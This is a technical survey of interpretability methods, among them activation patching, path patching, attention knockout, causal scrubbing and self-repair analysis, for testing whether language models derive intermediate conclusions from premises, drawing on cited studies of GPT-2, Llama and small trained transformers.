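The researchers studied Gemma-2-27B less thoroughly. They found similar families of heads in it, along with heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". Some of its fact-processing heads also influence the output without going through the decision heads, so even related models may use different routes.

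### Work that starts after the question

*A Implies B* calls the models' reasoning "lazy" because the main circuit becomes active mostly after the question. This conclusion is plausible, but the main experiment could hardly have produced a different result. When only the question differs, every state before it is identical in both runs, so patching those states has no effect, whatever the model computed there. If a model had already worked out C and E while reading the facts and only looked up the relevant result afterwards, patching would still have its first effects at the question.

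The paper contrasts these models with a three-layer transformer trained only on this task, which it describes as not lazy. In that model, a probe could identify the right fact for "D implies E" after layer 2 with over 97% accuracy. But the probe read the state at the letter in the question, so this result does not show that the small model does its work before the question either.

A better test of laziness would change a premise and follow the effect across positions, as in the invented example. If a model derives B while it reads the premises, changing P1 should produce an effect at the end of P2 in some middle layer. If it derives B only later, the effect should stay at P1's tokens until it appears at the question or the last position. The star would produce the same pattern, so researchers would also have to look for B at the question and every position after it.

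Patching may reveal an intermediate state that represents B as something still to prove, rather than as true. The heads in *A Implies B* start from the question, locate a rule that concludes the queried letter, and then locate that rule's facts. On the five-premise problem, a model that extended this method would go from C to P3, and from P3 to the need to prove B. Its answer would depend on the same premises, but a swap that assumed the state stored the truth of B would fail. *A Implies B* did not test longer chains, so this is only a possibility.

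### Syllogisms and written proofs

A premise can affect the answer in the expected way without the model combining premises as in the proof. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 Medium prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared its scores for C and B. They broke the link between the premises by replacing the second B with a new letter, then restored individual states from the original run.

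One head in layer 11 stood out. At the position of C, it attends to the second B and writes information that lowers the score for B. Earlier heads push the model to repeat the first premise, in which "All A are" is followed by B. Lowering B's score lets the model answer C. The answer depends on both premises, as in the gold tree, but Kim and colleagues describe the process as error correction rather than the systematic use of an inference rule.

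The circuit was also affected by irrelevant information when real words replaced the letters. In "All pilots are people. All people are blond", the word "pilots" should not affect the choice between "blond" and "people". Yet changing the subject of such syllogisms reduced the logit difference by 0.66 on average, compared with 0.00 for letters. When the premises were false, keeping only the circuit's heads no longer restored the model's normal performance.

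Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, studied models as they wrote out proofs in a symbolic format. The models were least certain when choosing a premise, deciding whether to add another, and choosing a rule. For each of these choices, the researchers changed a relevant fact or rule and measured how much of the correct token's probability returned when they restored one head:

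AIE = mean over prompts of [P(correct token, head restored) − P(correct token, altered prompt)]

AIE stands for average indirect effect. Restoring a head's activation at the changed text identifies heads that read the premise, while restoring it just before the choice identifies heads that help make the decision. In all four models tested, the reading heads were in earlier layers than the decision heads. One head in Llama-3.1-8B had an effect of over 30 percentage points on the choice of rule.

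The researchers then set the outputs of the most important heads, about 3% of the total, to zero. The share of correct proof steps on synthetic problems fell to nearly zero in every model, far lower than when they removed the same number of random heads. Phi-4's accuracy fell to 44.6% on ProntoQA, where random guessing would get half right, and to 29.2% on ProofWriter, where it would get a third right.

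This shows that the heads matter for these proofs. It doesn't show that their role is specific to deduction, because removing all of them also damaged performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, substantially more than removing random heads did. Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning for an internal state, so part of the collapse may reflect general disruption. A stronger control would remove heads equally influential on some other task.

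### Swapping an intermediate result

None of these three studies replaces an intermediate conclusion and predicts the new answer. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, do this for arithmetic. They trained a three-layer transformer that computes six internal vectors between the question and the answer instead of writing out its steps. Given three numbers, it has to calculate

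s₂ = x₁ · x₂ + 1 (mod 50)

answer = s₂ · x₃ + 1 (mod 50)

For 3, 4 and 5, s₂ is 13 and the answer is 16. For 2, 7 and 5, s₂ is 15 and the answer is 26. If researchers move the state that carries s₂ from the second problem to the first, the model should answer 26.

Liang and Pan made such swaps between problems with the same x₃ but different values of s₂. In a separate experiment, they blocked attention from the answer position to every thought position except one, counting the start and end markers as thought positions.

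| Position | Swaps that gave the donor's answer (%) | Accuracy with only this position open (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1 | 4.9 |
| Vector 1 | 80.1 | 87 |
| Vector 2 | 71.5 | 97 |
| Vector 5 | 0.5 | 47 |
| Vector 6 | 0 | 28 |

A probe could read s₂ from all six vectors, but swapping the last two almost never produced the donor's answer. Information can therefore be readable at a position that doesn't determine the answer.

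The second column shows that the model can still answer 47% of the problems when vector 5 is the only one available. Swapping vector 5 has almost no effect because the earlier vectors normally supply the same information. The start marker shows the reverse pattern because the answer position cannot get much from it directly, but swapping it changes the vectors that the model computes next.

Every donor's s₂ differed from the original problem's, so the swaps do not show whether anything else in the state affects the answer. Donors with the same s₂ would test this. For the problem above, a donor with 2, 6 and 5 also has an s₂ of 13, so the answer should stay at 16 if only s₂ matters. The result may not extend to longer problems. With four or more steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate values were readable, so the model did not appear to go through the full chain.

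Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, included the missing control. A looped transformer passes its states through the same block of layers several times. They studied one that follows a chain of ten relations from a starting entity, using facts that it learned in training, and runs its block six times. At the position of one relation, they replaced only the part of the state that a probe associates with the current entity:

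h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

Here P keeps only the directions that the probe uses to distinguish entities. The donor had a different starting entity but the same relations still to follow.

Swaps after the second to fifth passes made the model give the donor's final answer in 79% to 97% of cases, 67.5 to 81.6 percentage points more often than replacing an equally large component in random directions. Swaps in the first pass are weaker evidence, because random replacements there produced the donor's answer 51% of the time. When the donor had reached the same entity through a different relation, the model kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases, so the swapped part carries the entity and little else that affects the answer.

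Massoli and colleagues also checked the steps between the swap and the answer. For swaps in the second to fourth passes, probes could read the donor's next two entities after one further pass in 81% to 98% of cases. This is evidence of a link from one intermediate result to the next, a link that the BERT experiments by Geiger, Lu and colleagues did not test. But these links rely on facts stored in the model's weights, not on premises in the prompt.

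In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave looped transformers prompts listing every edge of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order. The task was to output the node reached after a given number of steps. Each edge works like a premise, and each node along the way works like an intermediate conclusion. Probes could decode these nodes in the correct order as the model repeated its block.

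The researchers then swapped states between prompts with the same edges but different starting nodes, and concluded that the model uses the intermediate nodes for its answer. But a state that carried only the starting node could also redirect the answer. They therefore repeated the test with donor prompts that had the same starting node but different edges, so the states could differ only in what the model had worked out along the way.

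An ordinary transformer with 32 separate layers solved the same task differently. In a four-step problem, Sesodia and colleagues could not read any node after the start until layer 26, but could read all of them by layer 30. A swap aimed at one intermediate node would therefore have only a few layers in which to work.

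## Testing one edge by path patching and blocked attention

Overwriting the state that holds B tests a node, because it shows whether the answer depends on that state. It cannot isolate an edge, which connects two nodes. In the invented example, inserting the altered state at the end of P2 had 80% of the effect of editing P1. That change could have reached the answer through P3, where the model combines B with another rule, or gone directly from P2 to the last position, and the patch alters both routes at once.

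Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that ordinary patching can't distinguish. In one, an early component affects the output only through a later one. In the other, the early component affects the output directly, and the later one reads its signal and boosts or dampens it. Patching either component changes the output in both cases. Path patching can distinguish them because it changes only what one component sends to another.

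### Four runs for one connection

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to study how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that first mentions Mary and John together and then ends with "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can swap one sender's contribution to a later head's input x and keep the rest:

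x* = x + s(p′) − s(p)

where s(p) is the sender's output on the original prompt and s(p′) its output on the altered one. Testing one connection takes four forward passes:

1. Run the altered prompt and store the sender's output.
2. Run the original prompt and store the output of every attention head.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's altered output, and hold all other heads at their stored values. Record what the receiver would now compute.
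4. Run the original prompt once more, insert the recorded value at the receiver, let everything after it compute as usual, and measure the logit difference.

The freezing in step 3 prevents the sender from affecting the receiver through a head in between. Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute, so their "direct" effects include routes through MLPs, and the formula for x* is exact only when no MLP lies between the sender and receiver. The receiver can be a head's query, keys or values, or the final residual stream that produces the logits.

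Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer, using altered prompts with three unrelated names. Three heads in later layers directly supported the right name by attending to it and copying it. Four earlier heads affected the answer through the queries of those three, steering them away from "John". Another four detected that "John" occurs twice, and affected the answer through the values of the steering heads. The researchers tested each of these links separately, which would also be necessary to establish a causal tree for premises. *A Implies B* also patched queries, keys and values separately, but each patch combined the contributions of all earlier components.

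Nguyen and colleagues used a looser version for the heads that write proofs. They corrupted one head, let the model recompute up to a second head, and copied only the second head's output into a clean run. They did not freeze the heads in between, so the procedure measures the first head's total effect on the second. Their map will therefore show a direct line between two heads even if one influences the other only through a third.

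### From P1 to B, and from B to C

When the premises are in their original order, testing the edge from P1 to B doesn't require path patching, because any difference in the state at the end of P2 must come from P1. If P4 stood between P1 and P2, its tokens could relay information from P1, and researchers would have to freeze them.

The edge from B to C does need it. Suppose the model holds B at the end of P2 after layer 8, in a state M, and C at the end of P3 after layer 16, in a state N. After running both prompts and storing their states, researchers:

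1. run the original prompt, but let the tokens of P3 read M(p′) instead of M(p), while the question and the last position still read M(p);
2. record the resulting state at the end of P3, N*;
3. run the original prompt again with N* in place, and measure the answer.

P1 keeps its original wording throughout, so P3 cannot learn of the change from P1 directly. Before looking at the answer, researchers can check how far the receiver moved:

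shift = (N* − N(p)) · (N(p′) − N(p)) / ‖N(p′) − N(p)‖²

A shift of 0 means the new B left the state at P3 unchanged in this direction, and a shift of 1 means it moved the state as far as editing P1 does. A large shift with an unchanged answer would suggest that the model derives C from B but computes its answer another way.

In the example with invented numbers, patching all of M lowered Y from +4 to −1.6. If sending the altered M only to P3 lowers Y to −0.9, that path has an effect of 4.9/7, or 0.7. If sending it only to the question and the last position lowers Y to +3.3, the route around P3 has an effect of 0.1. Most of B's influence then goes through P3, as the gold tree requires. The two effects add up to 0.8 here, the same as the effect of patching all of M, but in a nonlinear model they need not. The paired donors are still necessary because path patching shows which route an effect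 takes, not whether that route carries B.

Testing every edge takes a modest amount of compute at this scale. The five-premise problem has eleven possible edges, and testing them all takes 28 runs: one of the original prompt, five with a different premise altered in each, and two more for each edge. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts, and 200 problems of this kind would take 5,600 runs.

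### Testing several paths together

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input. Written out in full, its output is

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. Researchers can treat these as separate inputs and alter any of them. To test whether f₁ uses the output of f₀, they alter only the x that passes through f₀ in f₁(f₀(x) + x).

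A hypothesis is then a list of important paths. Researchers feed the altered prompt to all the other paths and compare the change in output with the change when they alter everything:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change with only the unimportant paths altered) / (average change with all paths altered)

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test a popular account of how transformers repeat earlier text, such as completing "N" with "athan" when "Nathan" has already appeared. In this account, an early head labels each token with the token before it. A later head, called an induction head, attends to a token whose label matches the current token and copies the token it labels.

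In a two-layer model, the paths this account predicts for the later heads' values, queries and keys explained 64%, 49% and 53% of the behaviour when tested one at a time, and 28% when tested together. The researchers raised the combined figure to 73.5% by adding paths, some of which let the heads match several preceding tokens instead of one. One of the heads also seemed to repeat some words simply because those words tend to recur.

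A premise tree could fail in the same way. Each of its edges may pass a separate test because the other routes still carry the original information. A joint test alters every route except the four gold edges and checks whether the answer stays the same. Even a perfect score would show only that these edges are sufficient. In Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' example of a majority vote among identical voters, any set of paths containing a majority fully explains the result, although the model counts every vote.

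### Blocking attention

Attention knockout tests an edge without an altered prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used it to find out when a model collects the information it needs to complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They add a mask m to the attention formula:

A(t, t′) = softmax over t′ of (q(t) · k(t′) / √d + m(t, t′))

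Setting m(t, t′) to minus infinity in every head of the chosen layers makes the attention weight from t to t′ zero in those layers. Stopping the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

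For the five-premise problem, blocking attention can distinguish the chain, the star and the surface shortcut. The table shows whether blocking should change the answer, assuming a chain model forms B at P2 and C at P3, and a star model combines the premises at the question or the last position.

| Blocked attention | Chain | Star | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| from P2 to P1 | changes | stays | stays |
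| from P3 to P2 | changes | stays | stays |
| from the question and last position to P1 | stays | changes | stays |
| from the question and last position to P3 | changes | changes | changes |
| from P5 to P4 (control) | stays | stays | stays |

Blocking attention is a less specific test than path patching. Blocking attention from P2 to P1 removes P2's access to whether A is true, but also to the fact that P1 mentions A, so the block may also affect a model that only links statements with a letter in common.

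Blocking an edge also strengthens the others, because the softmax makes the remaining weights sum to one. If a head places weights of 0.6 on P2, 0.3 on P3 and 0.1 elsewhere, blocking P2 raises the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. The answer might then change because of the extra weight on P3. Setting the weight on P2 to zero after the softmax would leave the other weights unchanged, but it would shrink the head's total output.

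Control edges help separate the effect of losing a premise from this disturbance. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) studies prompts that describe a cultural item and then offer two identities, only one of which goes with the item. The main test blocks attention from the matching identity to the item, and the control blocks attention from the other identity to the same item. For P1, the control could block P4, or randomly chosen edges in the same layers that carry about as much attention.

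Khan, P and Shaik (2026) used such controls in *Deneb-Vritra* to study Laya, an encoder that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. Its positions can attend in both directions. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version still picked the option with the correct name 66.9% of the time. Each option has a marker token from which the model computes the option's score. Stopping these markers from attending to their own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 cut that rate to 16.2%. Accuracy with the names in their proper places barely changed, from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the text or the other options had no effect. This is strong evidence that the shortcut of choosing by name runs through the edge from marker to name, and that the drop does not come from blocking attention in general.

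Khan and colleagues also compared these effects with the attention weights. Attention to the names, averaged over heads, was high in roughly the layers where blocking it mattered (a rank correlation of 0.73). Among individual heads the correlation was 0.01, so a head's attention did not indicate whether the answer depended on it. MechanisticProbe averages over heads, which seems a better choice given these results, although Laya's task involves no chain of premises.

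### Which layers to block, and what leaks through

Blocking attention in a single layer may achieve little because the next layer can fetch the same information. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked windows of nine layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 and five in the 28-layer GPT-J. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) uses three layers and reports similar results with other window sizes. Wider windows leave fewer layers that can fetch the information, but they locate the edge less precisely. Trying windows throughout the network is safer than guessing where the edge should be. Khan and colleagues, for example, had predicted in writing that their model would read names in the first third of its layers, but found that it did so in the middle.

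A block can also fail because it is applied at too late a layer. Once a model has copied information from a token into the residual stream at other positions, blocking attention to that token does not remove the information. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) identifies layers 0 and 17 as critical for access to the trigger tokens it studies.

The same leakage affects premises. Suppose the tokens of P2 copy "A is true" in layer 3 without combining it with the rule, and the last position reads both from there in layer 20. Blocking attention from the last position to P1 then leaves the answer unchanged, while blocking attention from P2 to P1 changes it. This star would therefore look like a chain in the table, even though the model never derives B before the end. Knockout correctly identifies the route through P2's tokens, but that route is not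 evidence that the model draws a conclusion there. Testing that requires swapping the state at P2 between suitable donors.

To measure the total effect of P1, researchers can block every later position from attending to it in all layers, as Bogdan and colleagues did with sentences of written reasoning. If this changes the answer but blocking only the last position's attention to P1 does not, the information travels through other positions. Researchers can then block those positions from attending to P1 one group at a time to find which ones carry the information.

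### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests a whole hypothesis about a model by making every replacement that the hypothesis allows. The method starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each step it makes two kinds of replacement:

- It replaces a state that supposedly represents some variable with the state from a random prompt on which that variable has the same value.
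- It replaces anything that supposedly doesn't matter with its value on any random prompt.

For the chain, the state for B could come from any prompt where B has the same truth value, even if the premises differ. Every input to C other than B and P3 could come from unrelated prompts. The method then rebuilds the replacement for B in the same way, from a P1 and a P2 taken from different prompts where each has the required meaning. If the model is a chain, it should still answer correctly. In a star, the replacements would scramble the information passing from P1 to the answer, and performance would drop.

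Redwood Research prefers to replace a state with one from a random prompt rather than with zeros or an average, because zeros and averages can put the model into states it never normally enters. A state from another prompt is similar to what the later layers normally receive, but it does not depend on the current problem.

The usual score is the share of the model's performance that survives:

recovered loss = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

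L is the average prediction error, or loss. L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements, and L_random is the loss from giving every token the same probability. With 35 possible tokens, L_random is ln 35, or about 3.56. If the intact model's loss is 0.02 and the replacements raise it to 0.20, the score is 0.95. If they make the model confidently wrong, with a loss of 5, the score is −0.41.

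A high score is weak evidence for a hypothesis that allows few replacements. The hypothesis that every connection matters scores 1 on any model, because the method has nothing to replace. Errors can also cancel because the score compares average losses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend measures that compare outputs prompt by prompt.

### A transformer that climbs trees

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) applied causal scrubbing to a task that resembles premise trees. They trained a six-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer, to find paths in binary trees of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's edges, followed by a goal and the root, and the model has to output the path from the root to the goal. It got the entire path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. Each edge works like a rule such as "A implies B", and the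 model has to combine several of them before it can output even the first step.

The model works backwards from the goal. In the first layer, the head copies each edge's starting node to the position of its end node, and copies the goal to the last position. A probe could then read whole edges perfectly at the end nodes. In each later layer, the head at the last position attends to the edge that leads into the current node and copies its starting node, so the six-layer model can move up the tree one level at a time, up to five levels.

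If this account is right, the head in layer ℓ should write the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal, and nothing else that matters. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node in that place. For paths of up to five edges, one less than the number of layers, the model kept close to 100% of its performance. This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give, because the replacement trees shared almost nothing with the originals except that node.

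The order of these steps also matters for swaps. The model reaches each intermediate node by working backwards from the goal, so its states record where the path has to come from. Researchers who assumed it worked forwards from the root would look for the wrong node at each layer, even if they had recovered every edge correctly.

### Parallel paths and a fallback

On paths longer than five edges, the account still fits the heads in the first four layers but not those in the last two, where replacing the heads' outputs made the model give wrong answers with high confidence.

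Brinkmann and colleagues found two further mechanisms. The first uses positions that hold nothing the task still needs, such as commas, as working memory. At each of these positions, the model selects a node and traces a path upward from it before reading the goal. The last position can then join these paths. For example, if it has traced the goal back to node 7, and another position has traced node 7 back to node 3, the model can move up several levels at once.

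A probe recovered these partial paths with an F1 of about 93%. To test whether the model used them, the researchers replaced the states at the working-memory positions after layer 4. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little effect at five, and a large effect beyond that. They also used attention knockout to find which of these positions mattered for a given tree, blocking attention to them from the last position in the final two layers to limit leakage.

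The second mechanism is a fallback for when the model can't trace the whole path. The last two heads raise the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own. This is a sensible guess because a child without any is a dead end unless it is the goal.

The researchers repeated the scrubbing test without replacing what the last two heads read from the working-memory positions and the edges' end nodes, and the model kept most of its performance at all path lengths. This supports the fuller account, but less strongly than the result for short paths, because this version of the test replaces less of the network.

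A probe for a single tree would miss much of this. On a long path, the last position initially holds only the part nearest the goal, and other positions hold the rest, along with pieces that turn out to be useless. The fallback also makes the answer depend on edges outside the correct path. Suppose the path continues through node 4, whose sibling, node 9, has no children. The fallback favours node 4. Adding a child to node 9 would remove this preference and could change the model's answer, even though the correct path would stay the same. To detect such a dependency, researchers have to test edges that the recovered tree leaves out.

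These results come from a model with 1.2 million parameters, trained only on this task. Its training data had shuffled edge lists, but the analysis covers only lists ordered from the bottom of the tree to the root. Brinkmann and colleagues report preliminary signs that other orders lead to similar mechanisms, with different positions serving as working memory.

### Searching for edges automatically

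Searching for edges without a hypothesis takes far more compute than testing eleven proposed ones. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. The earlier head can feed into the later head's query, keys or values, which makes 28,512 connections. Testing them all by exact path patching would need about 57,000 runs for a single pair of prompts.

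Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with a gradient. For an edge, it estimates

effect ≈ (s(p′) − s(p)) · ∇Y

where s is the sender's output, as before, and ∇Y is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the receiver's input on the original prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide the numbers for every edge at once.

Attribution patching assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change, which can fail badly in attention. Suppose a head places 99% of its weight on P1, and editing the prompt lowers P1's pre-softmax score by 10. The weight falls to about 0.5%, but the estimated fall is only about 10 percentage points because the gradient is nearly flat at 99%. Attribution patching would therefore underestimate an edge on which the model relies heavily. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using attribution patching to find promising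 candidates and then checking those with exact patching. The check removes false candidates but can't recover edges that the estimate missed.

Automated edge search can also use exact patches. It removes connections one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than some threshold. The result depends on the threshold and sometimes on the order of removal. If two routes are each enough to produce the answer, removing the first changes nothing, so the search discards it. The second then appears essential, and the search returns only one of the two routes.

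Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried an even simpler search over whole heads, on GPT-2 small's predictions of the second number in a range. They ranked the heads by individual effect and added them in that order. Two of the 144 heads recovered 72.8% of the loss, and eight recovered 98.0%. They regard this kind of list as a starting point for more precise hypotheses, because it identifies nodes but doesn't show which heads affect one another.

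## How an intervention can miss a dependency or invent one

A model may still use P1 even if its answer stays the same when researchers change P1, because a second route can produce the same answer. Patching a state can also change the answer by setting off a process that never runs on ordinary prompts, so the change doesn't show that the model normally uses that state.

### When one cause hides another

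Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains the first problem with an example from philosophy. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and each rock is enough to break it. The bottle would still break if only one of them threw, so testing one throw at a time makes it seem that neither had an effect. In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

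Overdetermination and preemption can both occur when the five-premise problem includes the extra rule "D implies C" (P6), which gives C a second proof from P4 and P6. The answer is overdetermined if the model works through both proofs. Preemption occurs if the model uses the first proof and turns to the second only if the first fails. In either case, the model still answers "true" after P1 is removed.

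To test whether a second route already supported the answer in the original run, researchers can corrupt the first route inside the model while keeping the second in its original state. If the answer stays the same, the second route was already supporting it; if the answer changes, the second route did not contribute in the original run.

Mueller wrote in 2024 that preemption was known in large language models, but that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in them. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add together, so removing one component still lowers the score a little. This is another reason to measure the logit difference and not just whether the answer flips.

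Mueller also warns against chaining edges. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. Ducking depends on the boulder and survival depends on ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. A prompt has the same structure if it contains P1 to P3 and two more rules, "if A is false, then G" and "G implies C". With A true, B depends on A, and C depends on B. But changing P1 to "A is false" leaves C true, because G now supports it. The edges from P1 to B and from B to C can both be real even though the answer does not depend on whether A is true.

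### Two premises, two structures

The smallest case has two premises and one conclusion. Let v be 1 if the model answers "true" and 0 otherwise. We compare a model that needs both premises to answer "true" with one that can do so from either premise alone.

| | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| v with neither premise | 0 | 0 |
| v with one premise | 0 | 1 |
| v with both premises | 1 | 1 |
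| Cost of removing one | 1 | 0 |
| Cost of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |

A Shapley value is a common way to divide credit among causes. It averages what a premise adds over every order in which the premises could arrive. If both are needed, a premise adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second. If either is enough, it adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so Shapley values cannot distinguish two structures that respond to premise ablation in opposite ways. The interaction term can:

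I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

This gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 when both are needed, and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either is enough.

When a conclusion has several proofs, researchers therefore have to remove sets of premises. Testing every set quickly becomes impractical, since 20 premises have over a million subsets, but a solver can list the proofs and show which sets matter. With P6 in the prompt, the two proofs use five premises, which form ten pairs. Six pairs take one premise from each proof, and removing any of these six pairs should change the answer. Removing any of the other four leaves one proof intact.

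A solver lists only valid proofs, and the model may have a route that isn't one. Suppose it derives C correctly but also uses the surface shortcut based on the word "implies", and either is enough. Changing P1 alone then has no effect. Researchers can remove the cue without changing the logic by rewording P3 as "C holds if B holds", which gives four prompts:

| | P3 with "implies" | P3 reworded |
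|---|---|---|
| P1 intact | true | true |
| P1 altered | true | false |

The dependence on P1 appears only in the reworded column. If researchers used only the original wording, they would conclude that the model ignores P1.

### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues found preemption in GPT-2 small. When they removed all three heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads took over. Four of these closely resembled the heads they replaced, but others normally did something else, such as copying both names equally.

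Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that the rest learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot explain every case. They removed one attention layer at a time as the model completed factual statements. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

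Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. They define it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the removal, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, which is the amount the head itself adds to that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

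Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Part of the repair came from normalization, without any other component taking over. Before computing its logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the number as a rough guide.

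A more recent breakdown in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) attributes more of the repair to other components. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, self-repair totaled 0.97 logits. The remaining heads and MLPs outside a group that normally suppresses copied tokens contributed 0.51 of those logits.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with 70% repair, an important head would still show 30% of its effect, which is usually enough to notice. The strongest edges in a causal tree should therefore remain detectable, but a weaker edge could easily disappear. Researchers cannot correct for repair with a single factor because its amount varies between heads.

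### Testing again after a removal

To find a backup, researchers can remove the components they already know about and then test all the others again. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this into a systematic search. They rank each component by how much its effect grows:

growth = effect with the known components removed − effect in the intact model

They tried this on the heads that Wang and colleagues had found. In their version of the experiment, removing the three main heads lowered the logit difference by 0.28 from 2.57, or 11%. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together. (They calculate interactions from damage, not performance, so the signs are the reverse of those in the two-premise table.)

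The search ranked a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues also prove that no score based only on the intact model can always succeed, because a completely idle backup looks the same as an irrelevant component until something else fails. They then removed the main heads while holding the identified backups at their original outputs. This time the logit difference fell sharply, as expected if the backups were idle in the intact model and compensated when the main heads were removed.

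Wang and colleagues ran a related check on the whole circuit they proposed, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the effects. The circuit alone kept 87% of the model's logit difference, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's and the model's logit differences 3.09 apart, compared with the model's normal logit difference of 3.56. A causal tree could similarly reproduce the model's answers to unedited prompts but fail to predict what happens after two premises are removed.

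### Backups or counterweights

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that other components take over when one is removed. They argue that some components always counteract a signal, so removing the signal also removes the counteraction. Rushing and Nanda had described the same effect for some neurons. If an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the early component also cancels the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

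Researchers should interpret a small effect differently depending on whether the model has a counterweight or an idle backup. With a counterweight, 0.3x is the correct total effect, and the direct effect of x exaggerates what the component achieves. With an idle backup, 0.3x understates what the component contributed to the original answer.

To distinguish backups from counterweights, Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal gradually. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion. They gave four models true and false statements and, in each model, identified one or two neurons that carried more than half of the verdict. They then moved these neurons' values step by step towards those on a matching statement with the opposite answer. Of 81 later components that these neurons could influence, 68 responded roughly linearly, and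 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the responses at three settings predicted the responses at two others with a typical error of 9% of each component's range.

This is strong evidence for counterweights in true-or-false judgements, but it doesn't rule out backups elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten name-copying heads that the researchers could test followed the pattern.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, also found that in undamaged models from five of seven families, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had written. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so this correction between layers cannot explain the backup heads that Wang and colleagues discovered there.

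### What replaces the missing state

Removing a component means replacing its output with something else, and the replacement can itself create an effect. Researchers mostly use zeros, the average over many prompts, or the state from another prompt (resampling). Rushing and Nanda compared all three on one head in a small model. On the tokens where the head mattered most, the final normalisation amplified the rest of the residual stream every time with zeros, 98.75% of the time with averages, and 90.66% with resampled states. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though that head had been helping to raise it.

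Ahmad and colleagues explain why setting a neuron to zero can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. On their scale, +1 leaves the neuron unchanged and −1 gives it the value from the counterpart. Setting it to zero on the true statement corresponds to −2, well past a full swap. On the false statement, zero corresponds to +2, which makes the neuron look even more "false" than before. In both cases, a researcher who meant to delete the neuron's information has inserted a strong signal for "false".

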